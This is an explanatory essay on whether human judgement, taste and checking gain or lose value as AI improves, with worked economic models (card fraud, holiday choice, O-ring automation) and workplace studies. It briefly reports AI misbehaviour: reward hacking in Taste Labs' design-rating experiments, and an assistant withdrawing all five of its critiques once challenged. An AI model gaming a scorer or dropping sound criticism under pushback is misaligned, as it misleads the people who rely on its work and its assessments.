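# Human judgement and taste as complements to AI, and the checking of AI work

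## What are judgement and taste, and why might AI make them scarce?

Judgement and taste are the abilities people use to choose when the facts alone do not settle the choice. The two terms were long used mainly in philosophy, criticism and the professions. They entered arguments about the labour market in the 2020s, when AI systems that produce text, code or images on request made first drafts much easier to produce. Many economists and technology executives now expect people to earn their living less by making things and more by deciding what to make and judging whether the result is good. Others think AI will take over those decisions too.

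A designer can ask an image model for a bakery's logo and have forty drafts a minute later. A few years ago she might have drawn three in a week, and drawing would have been most of the job. Now she still has to pick one, and the bakery will print it on every bag for ten years. Her choice involves at least four kinds of work, and public debate tends to call all of them "taste".

### What goes into a choice

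Some of it is prediction, such as guessing which logo passers-by will remember the next day. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction broadly, as using known information to generate new information, and argue that the recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction.

Judgement, in their sense, is deciding what matters and how much, so that a person can choose once the facts or predictions are in. The bakery's owner may care more about reassuring old customers than about catching the eye of new ones, and a forecast of what people remember can't determine how the designer should trade one against the other. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's software gives a 5 per cent chance of fraud. Approving an honest purchase earns the bank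 $2 and approving a fraudulent one loses it $100, so approval is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100, or −$3.10 on average. Refusing a fraud costs nothing, so the right choice depends on the cost of turning away an honest customer. If the bank puts that at $10 in lost goodwill, refusal costs $9.50 on average and the bank should approve. If it puts it at $1, refusal costs 95 cents and the bank should refuse, even though the forecast is the same.

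In Agrawal and colleagues' model, working out such values takes time and effort, and only people can do it. They assumed this because no AI of the time could work out what people value, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is still true. They also noted that human judgement can still be needed even if a particular job disappears. For example, a machine might estimate that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Somebody must then weigh what a biopsy would mean for the patient in each case, but they leave open whether that person will be a radiologist.

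Taste is the ability to tell better from worse options when no written rule or quick test settles it. Suppose the designer knows what the bakery wants, and six of the forty drafts deliver it equally well on anything she could measure. She may still see that one of them is better without being able to explain why. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what she is seeing. *Taste and the End of Scarcity*, Carter's essay for Harvard's school of public health, describes two of the positions. David Hume thought that practice and comparison could train a good judge. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that "good taste" mostly meant having absorbed the preferences of the powerful. If Bourdieu was even partly right, some of what the market pays for as taste is agreement with powerful people, and an AI could match that by learning what they like.

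Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a piece of work is correct and does what the client wanted. For a bakery's logo, this includes whether the name is spelled properly, whether people can read it at the size of a stamp, and whether it looks too much like a rival's trademark. These questions have answers, though finding them may take more work than making the draft did. A person can be good at checking and have poor taste, or the reverse. For example, a program can pass every test and still be a mess to work with, while a handsome chart can plot the wrong column.

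### Complements and substitutes

In economic terms, any of these abilities that is a complement to AI gains value as AI gets better or cheaper, and any that is a substitute loses value. Say a logo like the bakery's used to cost $1,000, of which $800 paid for drawing and $200 for two hours of choosing and advising, and ten shops a month bought one. AI cuts the cost of drawing to $10, so a logo now costs $210 and forty shops a month buy one. Choosing and advising now takes eighty hours a month instead of twenty, and a designer who does it well can probably raise her fee, so her choosing is a complement. An illustrator who only draws used to earn $800 a logo and now competes with AI that does the work for $10, so her drawing is a substitute.

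The designer in this example could also lose. If only ten shops ever want a logo, cheap drawing brings her no extra hours of work, and she gains only if clients spend some of their savings on better choosing. If a second AI picks the best draft for another $5, AI becomes a substitute for her choosing as well.

Agrawal and colleagues give the spreadsheet as an example of technology complementing human skill. In the late 1970s it took over the bookkeeper's job of recomputing accounts by hand and made accountants and analysts far more productive. But they do not think the pattern is general. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shows that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others, and the formal models show which.

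AI can make taste scarce by increasing the amount of work that needs judging, even if no one's taste declines. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that expertise is highly paid only when a task needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both keep moving traffic from hitting people, yet in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because controllers need years of training and guards need almost none. AI affects the first condition, the need for expertise. Carter describes an engineer who can produce in an afternoon what once took a team three months, so the work is now limited by selecting among options rather than generating them. This makes taste scarce only if people keep doing the selecting, and for a long time there was a good argument that they would.

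### Polanyi's paradox

Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. People ride bicycles and recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to state the rules they follow. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, and they call this kind of knowledge tacit. The paradox mattered for jobs because a conventional computer does only what a programmer has spelled out, so nobody could program it to do a task whose steps they couldn't write down.

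Autor uses the paradox to explain who gained and who lost from computerisation. Typists, bookkeepers and clerks worked by explicit rules, and computers replaced much of what they did. Doctors, lawyers and managers decided one-off cases partly by feel. Computers could not do that, but they made information easier to get, which made those decisions better informed and more valuable. This is the best precedent for the hope that AI will make human judgement more valuable.

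But the paradox only blocked automation that depended on a written rule, and machine learning doesn't need one. No one can write a rule for recognising a familiar face, but anyone can collect photographs labelled with names, and a learning system adjusts itself until its guesses match the names. In principle, a model could learn the designer's eye in the same way, by training on many thousands of examples of good designers choosing between two drafts. Autor concluded in 2024 that AI had reversed the old pattern, because it was unreliable with facts and rules but remarkably good at picking up tacit knowledge.

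There is some evidence of this from ordinary work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of customer service by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant captured the tacit knowledge of a firm's most productive agents and spread it to newer ones, who then improved faster. Another Brookings commentary, *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, objects that generative AI learns from documented data and so cannot capture what people know only through experience. According to MIT SHASS's *Why AI can’t replicate the experienced executive’s gut instinct* (2026), a Forbes article in August 2026 cited Autor's work on the paradox to argue that AI cannot match an executive's gut instinct. That is an odd use of his work, since he argued in 2024 that AI was escaping the paradox.

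The objection seems to confuse tacit knowledge, which its owner cannot state as a rule, with knowledge that leaves little record of the choices made. The best customer-service agents presumably could not have written a manual of their own skill, but their conversations showed it. The objection is stronger when a skill leaves few traces, or when nobody learns for years which choices were good. That is more true of an executive's decision to buy a rival firm than of a designer's choice between two typefaces.

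### The argument about taste in 2026

In February 2026 people argued about the question publicly, mostly on X. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that taste would matter more once anyone could make anything, because people would then differ mainly in what they chose to make. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill". Dane Knecht, the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, agreed with Graham and wrote that building was now easy and the hard part was knowing what to build. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Have good taste?*, collected these remarks for Fortune and presented OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as sharing this view. Altman's own post made a narrower point. While encouraging people to apply for recruiting work at OpenAI, he wrote that good research teams depend on context, taste and a feel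 for where the field is going.

These people were describing more than one ability. Graham and Knecht mostly describe judgement, since they are concerned with which goals are worth pursuing. The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives two other versions. For Shawn Wang, a developer who hosts the newsletter and podcast Latent Space, taste means a person guiding the machine and choosing between its many outputs, as the remedy for large amounts of generic AI material. For Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, taste in product design means anticipating what people want. That is prediction, which one would expect AI to do well, so a person can agree with Graham about the future and still doubt that Spiegel's kind of taste will be safe from AI.

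The best-known reply came from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. In *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026), he reported that when his instructions to OpenAI's new coding model left room for interpretation, the model tended to choose what he would have chosen. He rejected the idea that judgement is uniquely human, arguing that a model can learn anything for which data exists. The internet is full of recorded human judgement, he wrote, and AI companies were paying heavily for more data on judgement and taste. In a viral essay a few days later, he went further and wrote that the model had taste, or "something close enough that the distinction is starting not to matter" (quoted in the blog post *AI and taste*, 2026).

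Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal, as Pedro Pavón complained in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. Shumer himself still found the model weak at visual styling, and he preferred a competitor's model for designing prompts and agents. He specified the outcome, wrote the tests that would decide success and then left the model to work for hours. In the terms used here, he kept the judgement and designed the checking in advance, and the model made the many small decisions in between. Matching one user's preferences is a fairly modest form of taste, but it does suggest that plenty of what programmers call judgement is predictable from examples.

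His point about money has held up. Taste Labs, a San Francisco start-up with $18.5 million in venture funding, has tens of millions of dollars in revenue, according to newmoney's profile of its founder, *Thais Castello Branco*. The company pays about 1,000 creative professionals to rate work, and it breaks visual design down into measurable elements such as typography, colour and proportion, so that leading AI models can learn from the scores. This may not succeed, because the company's experiments have run into reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the scorers intended, according to AI Engineer's *AI training data and design evaluation infrastructure*.

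Other sceptics accept that taste is valuable now but doubt that it will stay so. *Taste Is Not a Moat*, by an engineer who has handed both coding and system design to AI, compares taste to an investor's edge over the market, which shrinks as others catch up. In its example, a marketer reviews twenty AI drafts, flags the three that feel subtly wrong, and works out why. Perhaps they are too eager, or in the wrong register for the audience. That remark becomes a standing instruction for the next hundred drafts. The marketer gets more done, but some of their tacit knowledge is now explicit and portable. Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, draws a parallel with "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to AI. Journalists had hailed it two years earlier as a profession with a future, but careful wording came to matter less as the models improved.

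On the other side, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* makes a commercial argument. Taste consists mostly of rejecting things, it argues, and a company that sells an assistant to everybody cannot let it reject most of what its users like. The essayist showed a draft of the piece to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which listed five flaws and withdrew all five when challenged. That was only one conversation, and the essayist judged the outcome. The argument applies better to general assistants than to AI as such, since a firm could sell a more selective model to a fashion house. The investor Will Manidis has a different objection, The Star reports. He thinks that even if the optimists are right, they are offering people a demotion from creating things to evaluating what a machine has made.

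### What the optimistic case depends on

The hope that people's value will shift to making choices depends on three claims: that AI cannot acquire judgement and taste, that people can check AI work well, and that they will keep the skill to do so. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. Most of the debate so far has been about the first claim, and researchers have directly tested whether AI can tell good ideas, experiments and designs from bad ones.

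Checking has had less attention in the debate, where people tend to assume that whoever asks for the work will notice if it is wrong. An early experiment by Noy and Zhang, described in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It gave some of its 453 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks typical of their occupations. A third of those with access reported handing in its first answer unchanged. Slightly more than half reported editing it, but on average they spent only 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting the text in, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. Those grades measured quality, and the drafts may have contained few errors, so this is weak evidence about catching mistakes, but it suggests that people may add little to a draft that already looks finished.

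Whether people will continue to have taste and judgement depends on how they acquire them. Jamey Gannon, a New York brand designer who teaches a course on directing AI, says in The Star's article that she doubts she could teach anyone taste, but that a student who watches every Wes Anderson film and spends an hour a day looking at images will have better taste within a year. Both can be true if taste is tacit, meaning that people can build it through practice but cannot teach it as a set of rules. Autor asks his students whether people can gain judgement without the grunt work that AI increasingly does for them. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a reply to Autor in Issues in Science and Technology, agrees that high-level judgement remains essential and raises the concern that AI will remove the struggle through which experts acquire it.

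Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues in *But where does taste come from?* that nearly everyone develops taste by making things, failing and finding out what they dislike, and that heavy use of AI dulls their ability to notice its faults. She grants that a few famous figures with strong taste, such as Steve Jobs and the record producer Rick Rubin, did not do the hands-on work themselves. But they directed practitioners who had exceptional taste of their own, she says, whereas someone directing a language model is directing an average. Her example of dulled taste is an article called "Taste Is All That's Left", which rose to the top of two programmers' forums while readers there complained that it sounded machine-written. Its author replied on one forum that he, too, had been feeling a drop in the quality and insight of his posts.

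## When does better AI raise the value of human judgement, and when does it lower it?

Better AI raises the value of judgement when it reveals more cases in which the right choice depends on what somebody cares about, and lowers it when it leaves fewer such cases. The same system can do both as it improves. The easiest illustration is the bank card example from Agrawal and colleagues, used here with new numbers.

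### A card payment at three levels of prediction

Suppose the bank earns 1 by approving an honest payment and loses 50 by approving a fraudulent one. Declining a fraudulent payment costs it nothing. Declining an honest one costs it c, which covers the customer's embarrassment at the till and the chance that they move to another bank. Judgement in this example means working out how large c is, which nobody has done yet.

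Without AI, the bank knows only that 1.23 per cent of payments are fraudulent. Approving a payment is worth 0.9877 × 1 − 0.0123 × 50, or about 0.37. Declining it is worth 0 if c is 0 and about −3.95 if c is 4. The bank approves every payment in both cases, so knowing c is worth nothing to it.

Now an AI system sorts the payments into three groups. The last three columns give the bank's average result per payment.

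| Group | Share of payments | Fraud risk | Approve | Decline, if c is 0 | Decline, if c is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 90% | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0 | −3.99 |
| Middle | 9% | 5% | −1.55 | 0 | −3.80 |
| High risk | 1% | 60% | −29.60 | 0 | −1.60 |

The bank should approve the low-risk payments and decline the high-risk ones whatever c is, but the right choice for the middle group depends on c. A bank that assumes c is 0 will decline these payments, and if c is really 4 it loses 3.80 on each instead of 1.55. Knowing c saves 2.25 per payment in that group, or about 0.20 when averaged over all payments. The AI is also worth more to a bank that knows c, so prediction and judgement are complements here. Sorting the payments adds 0.28 per payment for a bank that knows c is 4, and only 0.08 for one that wrongly assumes it is 0.

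With perfect prediction the bank declines every fraud and never turns away an honest customer, so c stops mattering again. It can stop mattering well before prediction is perfect. Suppose a more accurate system assigns a risk of only 0.2 per cent to eight of the nine percentage points in the middle group. The remaining point then carries a risk of about 43 per cent, and the bank should decline those payments whether c is 0 or 4.

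The value of human judgement depends on the number of borderline cases and how much the bank loses by getting one wrong. As AI improves, that number can rise and then fall. Judgement should hold its value longest where a single mistake is very expensive, because even a few borderline cases are then worth someone's attention.

### What to do once the facts are known

Perfect prediction makes judgement worthless to the bank only because everybody already knows what to do with a payment once they know it is legitimate. But a doctor may be certain that a mass is malignant and still not know whether an operation would be worth it to a 90-year-old patient. The formal model in Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 chapter covers such cases.

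In this model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which pays the same whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on which of two possible states of the world occurs. She doesn't know which state will occur or what the risky action would pay in either. She can learn the state through prediction and the payoff through judgement, which takes time.

In an invented example, a family is choosing a week's holiday. Their usual seaside hotel is worth 6 to them in any weather. A mountain hut would be worth either 10 or 0, and they won't know which until they have talked through what a week there would be like for them. The answer may be different for a hot week and a wet one. Both kinds of weather are equally likely, and before any discussion the family gives the hut an even chance of being worth 10 in each.

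If they neither talk nor look at a forecast, they book the hotel, because the hut is worth 5 on average. A perfect weather forecast alone changes nothing, because the hut is still worth 5 on average in whichever weather they expect. If talking took no effort and they had no forecast, they would book the hut only if they liked it in both kinds of weather, which has a one in four chance, and their average result would be 7. With a forecast as well, they would need to like it only in the coming weather, and their average result would be 8.

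But talking takes time. In the model, each period of thought succeeds with probability λ, and each period of delay reduces the payoff to a fraction δ of its value. Agrawal and colleagues combine these into one number, λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), which is the share of the payoff that remains after the delay. A share of 1 means judgement is instant, and a lower share means it is harder. The table shows what the family can expect at four levels of difficulty if it plans as well as possible.

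| Share of value left after thinking about one kind of weather | Result without forecast | Result with perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 6.21 | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.70, thinking is so slow that the family book the hotel even when they know the weather. At 0.80, the forecast makes thinking worthwhile because they need to imagine only the week they are going to get. At 0.92, they would think about one kind of weather even without a forecast. By the last row, they would consider both kinds without one, so the forecast saves them less and its value drops.

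Agrawal and colleagues prove this pattern in general. Prediction and judgement are complements up to the point where the decision-maker would think about the second state anyway, and substitutes beyond it. The chapter's summary, that the two are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult, covers only one end of the range. Still, Agrawal and colleagues expect the two to be complements normally. With more states, a single action is less likely to be best in all of them, and without prediction people fall back on a default that does well on average.

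Their extension to many states bears more directly on jobs. Suppose AI can recognise some situations exactly and cannot tell the rest apart. Each new situation it learns to recognise is one more in which people can use their judgement. But people soon learn the right response to common situations and can program a machine to give it. Situations that nobody can predict call for a default response, which a machine can also apply. That leaves people with the situations that AI can recognise but that are too rare for anyone to have settled on a response in advance.

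Better prediction widens this band of situations that people decide by adding rare ones. It also lets firms study those decisions and program them, which narrows the band by removing common situations. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as speculation and do not say whether the band will grow faster than it shrinks. If they are right, the usual belief that people are safest in the most complex work needs some revision, because a machine may apply a default to the very hardest cases.

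Agrawal and colleagues show in their 2018 paper that people will also delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. This is presumably because the improvement isn't worth the effort of providing the input.

### Seeing an opportunity and knowing which action to take

The 2019 model assumes that someone has already identified the decision to be made. Much of what Paul Graham and Dane Knecht meant by taste comes earlier, when a person notices that something is worth making or fixing. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) call the ability to see where to start or improve a piece of work opportunity judgement. They distinguish it from payoff judgement, which is knowing which action suits a given state and is the kind of judgement in the 2019 model. The title comes from Steve Jobs's description of the computer, and the paper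 treats both computers and AI as tools that do part of the mental work of carrying out a task.

In this model, a worker improves something in rounds. In each round she notices a possible improvement with probability γ and decides how much effort to put into it. The work ends the first time she notices nothing. If each improvement is worth M on average, net of her effort, the whole job is worth γM/(1 − γ), ignoring any loss from delay. The job is worth M for a designer who notices something half the time, and 9M for one who notices something nine times in ten. A tool that raises M from 2 to 3 therefore adds 1 for the first designer and 9 for the second. Because a useful tool always raises M in this model, it adds most for the people who notice the most to improve, so opportunity judgement, the ability to notice possible improvements, is always a complement to the tool.

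The word "always" depends on the assumption that the AI notices nothing itself. The paper says that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement, but its formal results hold γ fixed. Suppose instead that the AI's suggestions raise the weaker designer's γ from 0.5 to 0.9, while the better designer already sees everything it suggests. The value of the weaker designer's job then rises from 2 to 27 and the better designer's from 18 to 27, so being better at noticing opportunities no longer makes a designer's job more valuable. Opportunity judgement is therefore a safe complement only to AI that acts on instructions and does not suggest opportunities itself.

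Payoff judgement complements AI only if the AI's help outweighs any reduction in people's own effort. In the paper's example, a doctor diagnoses a patient and then has to know which treatment fits the diagnosis. She puts less effort into the diagnosis when an AI helps with it. Say she was right 70 per cent of the time without the AI. If she is now right 80 per cent of the time, her knowledge of treatments is worth more, because she can apply it to more correct diagnoses. If she cuts her effort so much that she is right only 65 per cent of the time, that knowledge is worth less, though she may still be better off because she has saved herself a lot of work.

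One paper on diagnostic AI proves that accuracy can't fall if the AI adds a fixed boost to the doctor's own effort. In general, though, accuracy can fall, and with the formulas the paper uses to study wages, the AI's help and the doctor's reduced effort cancel exactly. The value of payoff judgement therefore depends on how much people reduce their effort when a machine helps them, which we can't determine from theory. The paper also concludes that diagnostic AI should go first to doctors with the authority and knowledge to act on a diagnosis, since a better diagnosis is worth little to a doctor who can't treat the patient.

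AI substitutes for skill in carrying out the work. In the model, it therefore narrows the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers at first, and may later widen it as differences in judgement matter more. Researchers have begun to test this with experiments on who gains from AI.

Agrawal and colleagues also ask when a firm would remove the person altogether. They assume that somebody must set a fully automatic system's judgement before the task begins, so the system misses some opportunities a person on the spot would see. Because these losses compound, a designer who notices an improvement with probability 0.9 makes nine improvements on average, while a machine that notices one with probability 0.72 makes about 2.6. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because they also make the person's flexible judgement more productive.

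This conclusion looks fragile because it assumes that the machine's judgement stays the same while everything else about AI improves, when the same progress would probably improve both. If the machine noticed improvements with probability 0.89, it would make about eight improvements to the designer's nine, and a firm might well choose it on cost. An AI agent that can change its plan halfway through a task, like the coding model that Matt Shumer left to work for hours, also has judgement that isn't really fixed in advance.

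### When AI takes over some of the tasks

AI can make people's judgement more valuable by doing their other work, even if it doesn't help them judge. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) formalises this by applying a theory from the economist Michael Kremer to the tasks within one person's job. In 1993 Kremer described production as a series of steps in which one bad step can ruin the whole. He named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

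*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, describes a model in which a worker divides her day evenly among her tasks, the quality of each task depends on the time she gives it, and her output is the qualities multiplied together. Suppose she has four tasks and eight hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. She spends two hours on each, so her output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16.

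A machine now takes over one task and does it exactly as well as she did. She can spend 2.67 of her eight hours on each of the other three, and output rises to about 38. If the machine does its task only half as well as she did, output is still about 19. If it takes over three tasks at her old quality, she spends the whole day on the fourth and output reaches 64. But if the firm gives the machine the fourth task as well, output falls back to 16. Doing fewer tasks has made her harder to replace, because the machine would have to score 8 on the fourth task to avoid a loss, and it scores 2 on the others.

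Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism and draw three results from it. Nobody can work out the effect of automation one task at a time, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They add that indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, will overstate job losses when tasks are complements. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend the time on strategy. If judgement is what remains when the routine work is gone, the focus mechanism is a good argument that its value will rise.

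The argument assumes, among other things, that people do the remaining work better when they have more time for it, which may not hold for taste. In a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, co-host Seth Benzell raised the case of a basketball player, who needs to be both tall and agile. If a machine supplied the height, the player could not turn their own height into agility. Similarly, some doctors are bad with patients and would stay bad even with more time for them. Goldfarb answered that jobs consist of tasks, which take time, and that medicine could recruit different people once machines handle diagnosis. Recruiting different people may preserve the value of the task, but it doesn't help the doctor who now holds the job. A designer with a good eye may choose better among the forty logos after a day than after an hour, but one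 with a poor eye may still choose badly.

Customers must also want enough of the extra output, as with the bakery logos. The number of tasks in a job matters too. Long-haul trucking is mostly driving, so a machine that drives well removes the job and leaves the driver no other task to concentrate on. According to the newsletter essay, firms have more reason to automate the last task than any other. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm with 19 other tasks left must still pay the worker, while a firm with only that task left saves the whole wage. One reader commented that workers in such jobs would become "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans writes that once full automation is credible, the effect on wages is hard to predict, because the worker contributes more but the firm has a better alternative.

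Judgement also becomes more valuable when AI takes over the routine work around it, and less valuable when AI takes over the judgement itself. Gans describes work by Autor and the economist Neil Thompson, who look at how much expertise the remaining tasks require. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do the job and pay can rise. When a machine takes over the most demanding part of a job, such as a difficult diagnosis, more people can do the rest, and pay can fall even as employment grows. The remaining work may also turn out to be mostly checking, and a separate model by Catalini, Hui and Wu centres on the cost of that checking.

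### Can AI predict judgement itself?

The most serious objection to all of these models is that they merely assume some kind of judgement will be left to people. In the card example, c looks like a matter of judgement because nobody has measured it. But a bank can see from its records how many customers stopped using their cards after it declined their honest payments. With enough of these records, an AI could estimate c for each customer, and the judgement would become another prediction.

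Goldfarb accepts this in principle. He told Justified Posteriors that with enough data AI can learn to predict judgement, and that people then "move up the stack" to decisions that it cannot yet predict. He also said he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He credited the objection to Andrea Prat, a Columbia economist who commented on the 2019 chapter. However, Prat's *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019) takes nearly the opposite view, that judgement is a problem that "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". His example is a university that uses AI to choose students. The AI may predict an applicant's grades quite well, but the university doesn't know how admitting people with high grades will affect its reputation and finances decades later.

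In the interview Goldfarb gave several reasons why the prediction of judgement might stall. Most of them apply to human judges as well.

For some decisions, there may never be enough data. Prat's university will see only a few generations of graduates grow old. The people who run it have seen no more cases than the data contain, but they may have information that nobody wrote down. Goldfarb described a man who chooses AI tools for a large healthcare organisation. Twenty or more people come to him each week with something to sell, and he picks one or two. He knows which decisions his colleagues insist on making themselves, who has the power to block a change, and who would be miserable about it but unable to resist. This gives him a real advantage over a machine, though the advantage comes from working there. Goldfarb agreed that an AI could in principle do the job, but thought it was a long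 way from doing so.

Tastes also change, so a system that has learned last year's preferences may be wrong about this year's. A designer may likewise misjudge what a bakery's customers will like in ten years, and a creative director whose taste was formed in the 1990s may misjudge what people like now. Only someone choosing for herself largely avoids this problem, because her own current taste is what matters.

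A bank that declines a payment never learns what would have happened if it had approved it, so it cannot tell directly from its data whether the choice was right. The podcast's other host, Andrey Fradkin, pointed out that humans have the same problem, and Goldfarb agreed. Goldfarb said that this gap creates a need for a model of how the world works, and he suspected that large language models build something like one from their training text. Prat adds that fraudsters study a new detection system and change their behaviour in response, so the bank's past records no longer reflect how they act. He thinks the bank needs a theory of how people will respond, but his argument does not rule out an AI supplying that theory.

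Goldfarb's last reason is that goals are largely implicit. An AI told to design a good logo would have to infer a great deal that the owner didn't mention, and Goldfarb said he did not know whether machines could do this. A newly hired designer has the same problem, and wouldn't know that the owner's late mother drew the old logo unless somebody told her. The owner's position is different because an inference about what she wants is judged against what she actually wants. This is the basis for Goldfarb's limiting case, in which machines depend on people to know what people want and need, as long as the machines' purpose is to serve people.

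So the replies apply much more strongly to the person whose wants are at stake than to the professional who judges on her behalf. This matters for the labour market, because nearly all paid judgement is professional. The bakery owner's authority over her own wishes looks secure, but she earns no wage for it. The bakery pays the designer to know what its owner and customers will like, and the designer, like the AI, has to infer that.

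Professionals may still have a good deal of time. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data both improves how machines do their existing tasks and extends automation to new ones. They derive conditions under which machines end up doing only some tasks and conditions under which they do all of them. Even when automation is eventually complete, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law in time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. The model covers tasks in general rather than judgement specifically, but it suggests that the objection could be right about the end point and still be a poor guide to the next few decades. However, in the version where capital also accumulates, long-run wages stagnate while output grows explosively.

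For Goldfarb, judgement also includes deciding how many resources to spend on getting a prediction right. When Fradkin suggested that the model may already have that judgement, Goldfarb replied that even a very good model is sometimes wrong, and someone must decide how to act given that. A system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time may call for different precautions from one that is right 99.9999 per cent of the time, depending on how much harm a failure would do. By the arithmetic of the card example, Goldfarb's point is strongest where failures are catastrophic and weak for logos.

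Goldfarb also asked whose judgement an AI system applies. A firm that buys one lets the company that built it decide part of what matters, so he advises firms to settle what they want before they talk to sellers. The builders decide which errors to fix and which to accept, and their choices apply wherever the system runs. In the extreme case, he said, a few companies would have extraordinary power because AI spreads their judgement so widely. Human judgement could then be worth more than ever to the few people whose judgement the systems apply, and less to almost everyone else who now makes a living from it.

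## Do people with better judgement gain more from AI?

If judgement complements AI, people with better judgement should gain more from it, and the gap between strong and weak workers should widen. In most early studies the gap narrowed. Judgement may still complement AI, because AI also replaces skill in carrying out the work, and a weak worker may lack that skill but have good judgement. Researchers have rarely separated judgement from this skill. They usually rank people by their performance before they had AI, which depends on judgement but also on speed, product knowledge and, for people running shops, a good location.

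### Customer service and consulting

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the software company they worked for began giving them an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got access in different months, and the researchers compared those who had the assistant with those who did not yet.

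Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent among less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience and access to the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no access. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

This is weaker evidence against complementarity than it may look, because the assistant was copying good judgement. The developer trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Those agents ask more questions before they propose a solution, for example, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. The assistant passed some of their judgement on to novices, but it could offer the top performers only an imitation of their own. Novices also kept some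 of what they gained. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than they had been before they got it.

The best agents followed the suggestions more closely over time, even though this made their conversations marginally worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that this copying will leave future versions of the system with fewer original solutions to learn from.

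Results for other occupations are mixed, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026). In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, weaker writers improved most. In trials with 4,867 software developers, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, and juniors gained most. But 16 very experienced programmers, working on code they knew well, were 19 per cent slower with early-2025 AI tools, though they believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

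*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, found that the effect of AI depended on the task. The experiment gave some management consultants access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. On tasks the model could handle, consultants with access completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without it, and the less skilled gained most. On a task just outside the model's ability, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. The title refers to the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly, which people find hard to predict. The 19-point gap is an average, so it doesn't show whether consultants with better judgement avoided the mistake of relying on the model.

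### The Kenyan entrepreneurs

The strongest evidence that AI helps people with better judgement more comes from a 2023 trial of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). Their businesses included restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers gave a random half of the owners a business adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult on WhatsApp about anything. The other half received a business training guide, but only one owner in the study mentioned it afterwards, so the trial comes close to comparing AI advice with no advice.

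On average the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. In a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, owners whose businesses started above the median did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, and those whose businesses started below it did about 8 per cent worse. The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. If the adviser made no difference, a loss as large as the weaker group's would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and a gain as large as the stronger group's about seven times in a hundred. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent and says only that strong businesses "may have" gained.

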